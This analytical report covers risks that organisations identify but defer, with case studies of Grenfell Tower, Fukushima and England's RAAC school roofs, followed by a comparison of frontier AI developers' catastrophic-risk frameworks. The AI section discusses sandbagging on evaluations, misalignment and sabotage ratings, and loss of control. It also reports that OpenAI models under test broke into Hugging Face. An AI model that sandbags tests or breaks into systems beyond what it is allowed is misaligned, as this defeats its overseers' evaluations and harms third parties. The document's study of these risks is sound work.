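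The obvious explanation is that the budget grew. The administration asked for $1.5 trillion, 44% more than the year before, and the officers cited the budget's size or balance as their reason. Some of the remaining items also look like needs that a generous budget would leave until last. For example, the Navy's top priority was $50 million to build a submarine storage and maintenance facility one year earlier than planned.

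Even a larger budget can't remove every risk that money could reduce. Indo-Pacific Command listed $11 billion of unmet needs for 2025 and none two years later. The new budget may cover some of those needs, but the command may also have returned to a narrower idea of what belongs on the list, or decided to list nothing. An officer may also prefer not to contradict the President's largest ever budget request. Outsiders can't tell whether an officer has no serious needs left or has decided not to mention them.

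Commanders have sent Congress empty lists before, and not always after a record budget. In 2021 the heads of Strategic Command and Transportation Command listed no unfunded needs. Charles Richard, who led Strategic Command, wrote that the department had worked hard to balance its needs and that the budget adequately covered his command's priorities. A commander who took part in the budget debate and accepts the outcome can reasonably decline to reopen it in front of Congress.

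Even so, an empty or short list is poor evidence that few risks remain. The Air Force's list for 2027 consisted of 41 construction projects. The inspector general's audit, published within weeks of that list in May 2026, reported that bases had left ranked cyber weaknesses unaddressed because they lacked specialists. The two documents are consistent, since the bases had to put those needs in their own budgets. But a member of Congress who read only the list would not have known about the weaknesses.

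Congress could avoid some of this by asking every commander, whether or not they wanted more money, for the worst risks that would remain if the budget passed unchanged. An officer could answer without withdrawing support for the budget. Congressional staff could also check the answers against the department's vulnerability records to find serious weaknesses that nobody had mentioned.

In England, a hospital trust with a failing roof must report its repair backlog whether or not it is asking for money. But the national figures don't show which repair a trust would make next if it got another £1 million, whereas an American commander's ranked list shows what the commander would fund next. Congress has extended the requirement for such lists beyond the Pentagon to the intelligence agencies, the Coast Guard (which must send a separate list for its shore facilities) and the National Nuclear Security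 Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons.

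## Three cases in which a known risk was not fixed in time

A commander's list at least shows an unmet need to the people who control the money, but many warnings stop lower down. In each of these three cases, people had identified the hazard years earlier and proposed a fix. At Grenfell Tower in London, the warnings mostly stopped with the managers who ran the building. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, they stopped with the power company's executives. Warnings about England's schools reached the Treasury, which paid for part of what the education ministry wanted.

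### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the combustible cladding on the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats, and 72 people died. The cladding was the main reason the fire spread. Smoke also filled the lobbies, partly because many flat doors stayed open after residents left. The self-closing devices were broken or missing on 77 of 120 doors, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024). The inquiry considered this an important reason why many people could not get out while the stairs were still relatively clear.

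Kensington and Chelsea council owned the tower. A separate company, the Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), ran it along with the council's other homes, using the council's money. Residents held most of the seats on the company's board.

The TMO's managers had known about the doors since 2009, when a consultancy found that closers were missing or ineffective across its buildings. The consultancy also listed 19 ways in which the TMO appeared to be breaking fire safety law. Later inspections produced more repair jobs than the TMO could finish. A reviewer counted between 900 and 1,000 unfinished jobs in July 2013, and two years later 909 of 1,850 were incomplete. These counts include jobs that weren't due yet, but by March 2012 some high- and medium-risk work had already waited two years.

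The TMO's fire risk assessor, Carl Stokes, gave each job a priority, and managers sometimes tried to change it. In November 2015, three weeks after a serious fire at Adair Tower, another TMO block, Stokes rated fitting door closers there as high priority. The director in charge of buildings wanted this cut to "low" or "advice". He argued that the law didn't require closers on existing doors and that the TMO couldn't force leaseholders to fit them. The finance director and the chief executive supported him, and Stokes changed the rating to "strong advice". None of the three managers had fire safety training, and all three knew that the London Fire Brigade was concerned about closers.

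The TMO had a sensible rule requiring interim measures whenever high-priority repairs would miss their deadline. The inquiry found no occasion when managers had followed it. The TMO's repairs database had no field for recording interim measures, so nobody could have checked whether managers were following the rule.

After Adair Tower, the fire brigade wanted closers on every flat door and regular checks that they worked. In February 2017 the TMO estimated that half its homes had no closer and that 40% of the existing ones needed repair or replacement, so only about 30% of its homes had one that worked. Laura Johnson, the council's housing director, controlled the money and wanted to spread the installation over five years instead of three because that would be easier to fund. She turned down regular inspections on the grounds that they would be a continuing cost and that there was no evidence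 they would make residents safer. Inside Housing's *RBKC said no to fire door inspections* describes the brigade's repeated pressure for those checks. Johnson had taken no advice on how her decision would affect safety, and she later accepted that refusing inspections had been wrong.

FPA's *London borough increases fire safety work budget* (2026) reports that Kingston upon Thames, another London borough, approved an extra £2.9 million to finish its fire safety works, with 935 jobs remaining. That is about £3,100 a job. At that rate, the TMO's 909 jobs would have cost about £2.8 million, but the two lists contain different work at different prices, so the real figure could easily have been twice or half as much.

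The TMO's board might have pushed for the money if it had known. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that Robert Black, the chief executive, consistently failed to tell the board or the council's committees about the fire brigade's concerns. The board's report on the consultancy's work in 2009 left out the 19 breaches. The board also did not hear about a formal notice that the brigade issued for Adair Tower less than three weeks before the fire there. Black could not explain most of these omissions. He denied deliberately withholding information about a possible prosecution, but the inquiry did not accept that the omission was merely an oversight. In November 2016 the brigade issued a notice about closers at Grenfell Tower, with a deadline of 18 May 2017. The inquiry found no evidence that the council's housing committee ever heard of it.

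Sources conflict on whether the board was told about the backlog. Inside Housing's *Six key failures in the way Grenfell Tower was managed* cites board papers that recorded 1,400 unfinished jobs by March 2014, whereas the inquiry's final report concludes that managers apparently never reported the need for repairs, or the delays, to the board. Either way, directors could have learned little from the number alone about which residents were in danger.

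It isn't clear that money was the obstacle. Janice Wray, the health and safety manager, believed no extra funds were available. The finance director, Barbara Matthews, could not remember the council ever refusing a request, but she didn't ask for more staff to help Wray because she doubted she could make a strong enough case. The inquiry could not determine whether the TMO was short of funds. Many of these mitigations therefore went unfunded without anyone seriously trying to get money for them.

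Kensington and Chelsea Council has since taken its housing back from the company and set up its own fire safety team, according to its *Council’s response to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report*. In the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026), ministers said that by the end of 2029 they expected to have carried out all 61 of the inquiry recommendations they are tracking.

### Fukushima Daiichi

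On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan's north-east coast sent a tsunami about 15 metres high over the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The ground around its oldest reactors was 10 metres above sea level. The water flooded the emergency generators, three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

In July 2002 the government's earthquake research headquarters had published a long-term assessment warning that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2, of a kind that produces unusually large tsunamis, could strike anywhere along the trench off that coast. It put the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any given stretch. It graded its confidence in those probabilities C on a scale from A to D, which made the risk harder to rank.

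In 2008 a subsidiary of the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), used the assessment to estimate a maximum tsunami of 15.7 metres, as The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports. TEPCO had been planning for a tsunami of about 6 metres. Japan's government investigation committee found that in June 2008 engineers told Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, that a sea wall might cost tens of billions of yen and take four years to build. At the end of July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study how the company should estimate tsunamis. The study was still unfinished when the tsunami hit the plant. TEPCO had told the nuclear regulator about the 15.7-metre estimate four days earlier.

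Commissioning research was a defensible response to an estimate graded C, but the risk remained while the research went on, and TEPCO put no compensating measure in place. According to AFP's *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned* (2025), shareholders later argued that the company could have moved an emergency power source to higher ground. Watertight doors around the electrical rooms were another option. Either measure would have cost far less than a wall and could have gone ahead during the study.

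Courts have disagreed about whether the executives should have acted. Two sets of cases concern the executives, and a third concerns the Japanese state.

| Date | Court and case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court, criminal trial | Three former executives not guilty of negligence |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court, victims' claims against the state | State not liable |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court, shareholders' suit | Four former executives must pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen |
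| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court, criminal appeal | Acquittals upheld |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court, criminal appeal | Acquittals of the two surviving defendants final |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court, shareholders' suit | Payment order overturned |

In the shareholders' suit, as in the Delaware cases, any damages would have gone to the company. JURIST's *Japan court rules TEPCO executives liable for Fukushima meltdown* (2022) reports that 48 shareholders sued in 2012 and that the court found the executives had ignored warnings based on scientific data. According to CNIC's *News Watch*, a bulletin from a Japanese anti-nuclear organisation, the damages were 13.321 trillion yen (more than $90 billion), which four individuals could never have paid.

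The main disagreement was over the 2002 assessment. In 2022 the district court found that it had "a considerable scientific reliability" and that nuclear operators must prevent a catastrophic accident even if the possibility is remote. The High Court overturned that decision in 2025 because it found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, as JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports. The experts' predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's copy of an Associated Press report, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The plaintiffs said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

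For a time, the civil and criminal courts disagreed about the same executives. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* notes that the High Court's 2023 decision in the criminal case conflicted with the civil order to pay. In principle both could stand, because a criminal conviction requires stronger proof. But the 2025 ruling also protects directors who wait for better science before spending money on a rare disaster. Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for extremely unlikely but highly damaging accidents. If directors are not liable for waiting, the requirement to act has to come from the regulator, and Japan's regulator had not ordered TEPCO to raise its defences.

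### England's school buildings

Between the 1950s and the mid-1990s, builders put roofs of reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete (RAAC) on many English schools. The material is light and full of air bubbles, and it can collapse with little or no warning. In 1999 a committee of structural engineers recommended inspecting the older roofs. In July 2018 one collapsed at a primary school in Kent on a weekend, when nobody was underneath.

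The education ministry heard about the Kent roof in October 2018 and sent out a warning in December. It didn't ask every organisation responsible for schools whether its buildings contained the concrete until March 2022. The National Audit Office's *Condition of school buildings* (2023) reports that by May 2023 the ministry had found 572 schools where the concrete might be present. Specialists had visited 196 of them and confirmed it in 65, of which 24 needed immediate action.

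Since summer 2021, the ministry's risk register had described the risk of death or injury from a school building collapsing or failing as "critical and very likely". The ministry judged that its existing measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that the best further measure was more rebuilding. The government's central risk register also included the danger, in a broader entry on unsafe public property.

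By then the ministry had asked for the money. In 2020 it told the Treasury that it would eventually need £5.3 billion a year to maintain school buildings and rebuild about 200 schools annually. Because expanding the programme would take time, it requested an average of £4 billion a year for 2021 to 2025. The Treasury gave it £3.1 billion a year and agreed to rebuild 50 schools annually. Rebuilding all of England's 21,600 state schools at that rate would take 432 years. Many of the most worrying buildings date from the decades after the Second World War and were designed to last 30 to 40 years.

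In September 2023, Jonathan Slater, the ministry's top civil servant until 2020, described how school rebuilding had been funded. According to Civil Service World's *Sunak cut school rebuilding despite ‘critical risk to life’ warnings*, a survey had found that 300 to 400 schools a year needed replacing, but the ministry asked for funding for 200 because that seemed practical. The Treasury had been paying for 100. Under Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, it cut the number to 50 in 2020 and kept it there in 2021. Dickens, in *RAAC*, quotes Slater as saying that officials had warned of a "critical risk to life if this programme is not funded". Slater also said that ministers' top priority at the time was opening new schools.

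Sunak, by then prime minister, called it "completely and utterly wrong" to say that he had cut the funding. He said that 50 schools a year matched the previous decade, but Dickens points out that the earlier programme averaged 77. The education secretary, Gillian Keegan, replied that every department asks for more than it gets and has to show value for money. Sunak's reply compares spending between years, so it doesn't address the size of the danger. Keegan's is more persuasive, because the Treasury receives many requests labelled urgent and can't verify each one from its label alone. The schools minister, Nick Gibb, acknowledged that the Treasury had given less than the ministry requested, according to Full Fact's *What happened to school rebuilding funding when Rishi Sunak was chancellor?*. A former minister said the Treasury had also refused a long-term budget, according to Schools Week's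 *RAAC*.

More rebuilding money would have only partly solved the problem with this concrete. Slater's estimate of 300 to 400 schools came from a different problem, post-war buildings assembled from factory-made parts, and nobody yet knew which schools had the dangerous roofs. The ministry did replace some, and Schools Week found that ministers had scrapped planned rebuilds or rejected bids for dozens of affected schools. A larger programme would have reached more of them, but partly by luck. The ministry was also slow to use the money it had. By March 2023 it had awarded 24 rebuilding contracts against a forecast of 83, largely because construction firms were wary of inflation.

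Finding the roofs was much cheaper than replacing them. The ministry set aside £6 million for 600 specialist assessments, or £10,000 each. It could probably have paid for these from its own budget soon after the Kent collapse, while it waited for a decision on the billions it had requested. A large unfunded request can draw attention away from a small measure that an organisation could take without outside approval.

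In the summer of 2023 officials learned of roofs that had collapsed without showing signs of deterioration. On 31 August, days before term began, the ministry changed its safety guidance. It told 104 schools to close the affected buildings, and at least 147 schools were soon partly closed. The next government promised about £2.4 billion a year for rebuilding over four years, according to Education Business' *£2.4bn a year for school rebuilding programme* (2025), and extended the programme to 2034–35.

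### Why people soften bad news

In the schools case the warning reached the Treasury in strong language, but in the Grenfell case the warnings got weaker at almost every step at the TMO. Matt Hodgson, the reviewer who counted the 900 to 1,000 unfinished jobs in July 2013, produced a second version of his report in September that replaced the total with the percentage of high-priority jobs each team had completed. Apps, in *'A culture of concealment that started at the top'*, adds that Black did not tell the board about the 39 failings Hodgson had found.

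Psychologists have studied this kind of filtering since at least 1970, when Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described the "MUM effect", for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". In their experiment, students took a telephone message telling another participant, who had not yet arrived, to call home about either good or bad news. When he arrived, students with good news were more likely to tell him which kind it was. The students had no reason to fear punishment, so reluctance to deliver bad news doesn't depend on having a harsh boss.

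The reluctance is also reasonable. In 2019 Leslie John, Hayley Blunden and Heidi Liu published eleven experiments in which people disliked whoever brought them bad news, even when the messenger clearly had no part in causing it. Most of the experiments involved strangers and small stakes, and a manager who brings the same bad news to the same director every quarter has more to lose.

Research inside companies has found similar results but relies more on what people report about themselves. In 1962, William Read asked both members of about fifty pairs of managers and their bosses at three large American companies to rank the manager's work problems by difficulty. The more a manager wanted promotion, the less the two rankings agreed, which suggests that ambitious managers told their bosses less about their problems. The link was stronger when managers did not trust their boss. This is a correlation,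 so the rankings might also have differed because ambitious managers had bosses who paid less attention.

In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in several industries, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers. The sample was small, and a single occasion in a whole career was enough to be counted in the 85%.

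James Detert and Amy Edmondson found a reason for silence closer to what Matthews described. In research published in 2011, they interviewed 190 employees of a large technology company, then tested what they learned with surveys in other workplaces. Many people held unspoken rules about speaking up, one of which was that nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution. This rule is very harmful for catastrophic risks, because good data are often available only after the accident.

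Project reports are a better comparison for a repairs backlog, because they are written regularly for senior managers. In 2007 Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed software project managers about their status reports. The managers said they biased 60% of these reports, and were twice as likely to make a project look better than it was as to make it look worse. People probably under-report their own distortions, so the true rate may be higher.

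Several small distortions can add up to a large one. At the TMO, a warning about doors had to go from the assessor to the safety manager, the finance director, the chief executive, the board and the council's committee. If it kept its full strength 80% of the time at each of these five steps, it would arrive intact about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power), even with fairly honest people throughout the chain. The 80% is only an assumption, and real steps are not independent, since a chief executive who dislikes bad news affects everybody below.

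Shortening the chain may therefore do more than asking people to be braver. The fire brigade could have sent its notices directly to the TMO's board as well as to its managers. Organisations can also make speaking up less risky. In a study of hospital wards in the 1990s, Edmondson found that the better-led teams reported more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to. A department that reports few problems may therefore have few, or its staff may be afraid to report them.

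### How many deferred risks end without a disaster

All three cases attracted attention because something went wrong, so they are a poor sample of deferred repairs. Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the decision. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave students a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them to estimate from it how likely a British victory had been. Students who did not know the result put the chance at 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%.

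Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the same bias on a safety decision in 1995. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a bridge operator to reduce the risk of a flood, and about a quarter said yes. They told others that the city had decided against it and a flood had followed, then asked whether the city was negligent. More than half said yes. Warning them about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

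Success, by contrast, makes risky decisions look better than they were. In a 2008 study, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to assess a manager who had taken a risk with a spacecraft. Participants rated the manager nearly as highly when only luck had prevented a failure as when the mission had gone well. Many deferred repairs are near misses of this kind, and few people examine them afterwards.

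The rarity of such events makes this worse. The Japanese government's estimate of a 6% chance over 30 years is equivalent to about 1 in 500 a year. A company that defers action on such a risk for three years has about a 0.6% chance of suffering the disaster in that time. If a hundred companies each deferred action for three years on independent risks of this size, there would be a better than even chance that none of them suffered the disaster, and all hundred would look prudent.

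The wall could still have been worth buying. With a 1 in 500 yearly chance and the 13.3 trillion yen loss that the court used, the expected loss is about 27 billion yen a year, so a wall costing tens of billions would pay for itself within a few years. The 15.7-metre figure assumed the earthquake was in the worst position, so the true chance of such a wave was lower. Even if it was ten times lower, the expected loss over 20 years would be about 53 billion yen, similar to the cost of the wall. Both the loss and the wall's effectiveness are uncertain. In 2022 a majority of the Supreme Court thought that a wall designed from the estimate would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami that came, which is a stronger argument against the wall than against raising the generators.

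Hindsight also affects the Grenfell case. When Wray asked other landlords in January 2016 how they checked door closers, five replied. Three made informal checks, but none had the formal inspection system that Johnson was refusing. A long list of unfinished work is not unusual either. Kingston still had 935 of its 4,138 fire safety jobs open in March 2026, though the council had published the number and approved money to finish within a year. The cladding, the worst hazard at Grenfell, was not on the TMO's list, so finishing every job would have improved people's chances of escape but would not have stopped the fire from spreading up the building.

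*Condition of school buildings* reports that the ministry knew of 56 temporary school closures caused by building problems between 2017 and March 2023, and of no injuries to pupils or staff from structural failures. Schools did not have to report closures, so the true number is probably higher. The lack of injuries doesn't show that the "critical and very likely" rating was wrong, since the Kent roof would have fallen on children if it had collapsed on a school day, but it does mean that ministers who funded 50 rebuilds a year had no deaths to account for up to that point.

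None of the three investigations counted how many equally ranked risks their organisations, or others like them, had deferred without harm. The Navy's review of the Osprey came closer, because it checked the most serious open risks against flight records. A fuller count would follow every deferred item, including those that caused no harm. Suppose a landlord defers 400 high-rated repairs and 1,000 medium-rated ones for an average of two years each, and four of the high-rated defects and ten of the medium-rated ones hurt someone. Each year, 1 in 200 deferred repairs in both groups led to harm, so the ratings did not help the landlord decide where to spend first.

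England's hospitals could probably do this now, because trusts already report their repair backlog by risk class and the incidents that building failures cause. The results would mostly concern leaks and power cuts. For events as rare as Fukushima, it would take thousands of years of records from comparable plants, so reviewers can only examine how people made the decision. They can check whether the person entitled to accept the risk knew about it, whether anyone had asked for the money, and what protected people in the meantime. The TMO's managers would have failed that review on 13 June 2017, the day before the fire, when its safety committee met and Matthews again expressed concern about the number of unfinished jobs.

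## How AI developers rank catastrophic risks

TEPCO's engineers had past earthquakes to argue about, but frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, are trying to prevent catastrophes that have never happened, such as an epidemic started by someone who made a weapon with a chatbot's help. Each company picks a few categories of threat and sets a *capability threshold* for each, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before the company must strengthen its safeguards. Most don't publish a list of dangers ordered by probability and severity.

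The American military standard also doesn't use probabilities to rate software. A developer can test whether a model finds security flaws, but nobody can test how many criminals will use it to attack hospitals next year. The drawback of thresholds is that they don't rank the risk categories against each other. If a model crosses both the cyberattack and biological weapons thresholds, it needs both sets of safeguards, and the company has to decide which to pay for first.

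### OpenAI's categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest rules for what gets onto the list. OpenAI makes a capability a *tracked category* if the risk it creates passes five tests:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
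- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools available in, for example, 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible could stop it once it has begun.

Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research) meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI studies five others as *research categories*: long-range autonomy, replicating and surviving without human help, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological threats, and *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could.

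The tests work as a filter, and likelihood enters only through the first, which a remote danger can pass as easily as a probable one. Under the measurability test, a danger that nobody can measure yet gets less attention, even if it could distort the other measurements. For example, a model that sandbagged on a biology test would make the biological category look safe. OpenAI addresses this by using testing methods that overcome sandbagging, or else by assuming a conservative upper limit for the model's true ability.

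The last test excludes slow harms, much as Britain's risk register leaves chronic risks off its chart. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It deals with persuasion through rules on how its models behave, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

OpenAI's tracked categories have two capability levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing the model. A Critical capability opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent, and the safeguards must also be in place during development. In biology, a High model gives meaningful help to novices who want to create known threats, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat.

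### The first Critical rating

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the conclusion to expert assessments and to internal tests over the previous few days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold.

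The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at this level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new, stricter security controls, and it began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent. This pause was narrower than a full halt, but it may be consistent with the framework if the new controls count as the required safeguards, which OpenAI would then have specified within days of needing them.

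On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted the same day, OpenAI named two recent developments that had underscored the risks: the evidence about Astra, and a July incident in which OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

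The new version does not seem to have appeared by early December. The September announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes changes in practice, such as a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

### What the law adds to the list

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without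 meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

The European Union's AI Act uses a broader term, *systemic risk*, which covers harm that the most capable general-purpose models could spread widely, including harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may express the estimate as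 a word such as "moderate" or as a position on a risk matrix, the kind of grid that Cox criticised.

OpenAI responded on 28 May 2026 with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the four European categories. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The differences between the two frameworks' lists of risks show the effect of the law.

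| Danger | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Governance framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Same category as biological and chemical, but a lower priority |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Three tiers |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Loss of control | Spread over several research categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
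| Manipulation | Outside the framework | Listed, but without settled tiers |

Persuasion was therefore back on a list under another name thirteen months after OpenAI had removed it. The harm threshold also fell from thousands of casualties to 50. OpenAI's restatement of the Californian test counts only deaths, although the law also counts serious injuries.

For weapons and cyberattacks, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the old High and Critical levels, so the main change is in what the list covers. OpenAI says in the new framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for every category except manipulation. But it defines the tiers by what a model can do, so outsiders can't tell from them whether OpenAI thinks a cyber catastrophe is more likely than a biological one.

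### Anthropic's four threats

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets out four threats, each with a threshold.

| Threat | Anthropic's threshold | Nearest OpenAI level |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | High, biological and chemical |
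| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A model can stand in for the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Critical, biological and chemical |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A model has enough trust, access and autonomy that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Research categories |
| Automated research and development | A model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Critical, self-improvement |

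"Misaligned" means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Doubling the pace means achieving two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year's progress is equivalent to making training nine times larger, with a threefold gain from computing power and another from better methods. At double the pace, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either an AI researcher better than any human or a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months, which is a higher bar for speed than Anthropic's.

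The largest difference is that Anthropic has no category for cyberattacks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this odd but accepts there is an argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough. As a result, the capability that led OpenAI to give its first Critical rating would not, by itself, cross any of Anthropic's thresholds.

Crossing a threshold also has different consequences at the two companies. For each threat, Anthropic separates the measures it plans to take itself from those it recommends to the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. Its reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies could set the pace of development.

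Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel weapons in May this year "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). A model met the old threshold if it could "significantly help" the people who might build such weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic now reports that its models may significantly help those people but do not meet the new threshold.

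A team of car engineers could avoid work by re-rating a fault from 5 to 4, and revising a threshold has the same effect, whether or not anyone intends it. The new wording may well be better, because a lack of expertise probably stops most groups from building a novel weapon. Still, Anthropic could remove the doubt by publishing its verdict under both the old and new wording the first time it applies a revised threshold. According to thezvi, a frontier company would probably rewrite a threshold if its model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and would treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it was technically below it. If so, the thresholds matter less than the judgement of the people applying them.

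### Other developers

The other large developers also use categories and thresholds, but they differ over what counts as crossing one.

| Developer and framework | Categories | What raises the level of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and models that might resist human control | A model reaches a "critical capability level", or a warning level set below it |
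| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) | Cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons | A model gives significant help towards a specific catastrophic scenario (High) or uniquely enables it (Critical) |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) | Malicious use and loss of control | A model does badly on set tests, such as answering one in 20 or more of the requests it should refuse |
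| Shanghai AI Laboratory with Concordia AI, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (July 2025) | Misuse and loss of control, among others | A model crosses a "yellow line", which is a warning, or a "red line", which it must not cross |

Google DeepMind starts from a severe harm, traces how a model could contribute to it, and sets the threshold at the lowest level of ability that would let the model do so. Meta also starts from the harm, and OpenAI says Meta's framework influenced its own five tests. Meta's Critical level is hard to reach because a model must "uniquely" enable an attack. A model that gives a terrorist a great deal of help doesn't meet that condition if another model could give the same help.

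xAI's figures look like the numerical limits that engineers use, but they measure how well a safeguard works and not how much harm would follow if it failed. A model that answers one dangerous request in 25 passes, whether ten people ask or ten million. None of the four companies ranks its categories by a stated probability of harm.

### Anthropic's ratings in 2026

The closest thing to a published ranking is in Anthropic's Risk Reports, which its policy has required every three to six months since February 2026. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), rated the four threats in words and focused mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

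| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

These ratings are for residual risk, after Anthropic's safeguards. For each threat, the company aims to assess both the *marginal risk* its models add to what other developers' models already pose and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

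In its February report, Anthropic prioritised sabotage that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. If the chance without sabotage is *p* and the harm is *H*, the expected harm without sabotage is *p* × *H*, and an increase of half adds 0.5 × *p* × *H*. Anthropic concluded that the expected harm from sabotage was about half that of the catastrophe. This ranks the two threats without an estimate of *p*, but it doesn't show whether either is large enough to justify stopping work.

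Anthropic nevertheless concluded that its development of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Such a test needs rough estimates of both the costs and the benefits, and readers who disagree with the conclusion can't tell from the word "low" which figure to dispute.

The second report came out on 14 August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, formerly the sabotage category, from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Anthropic also asked one of its own models to review the draft, and the review revealed that senior staff had argued on both sides.

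The other ratings are harder to compare. Anthropic corrected its February rating for known weapons to "low" after finding that a safeguard had been inactive on some of its systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, reports that automated research stayed at "low", but the February table lists it as "very low". If the blogger is right about August, that rating rose too.

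In the August report, Anthropic breaks the misalignment risk into parts. For each kind of misalignment, the risk is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm the safeguards would miss. Anthropic then argues that the parts are small, but it does so in words, which can't be multiplied. If "unlikely" means a 10% chance and "likely to be mitigated" means that safeguards miss 20% of the harm, the product is 2%. If the same words mean 1% and 5%, the product is 0.05%, 40 times smaller.

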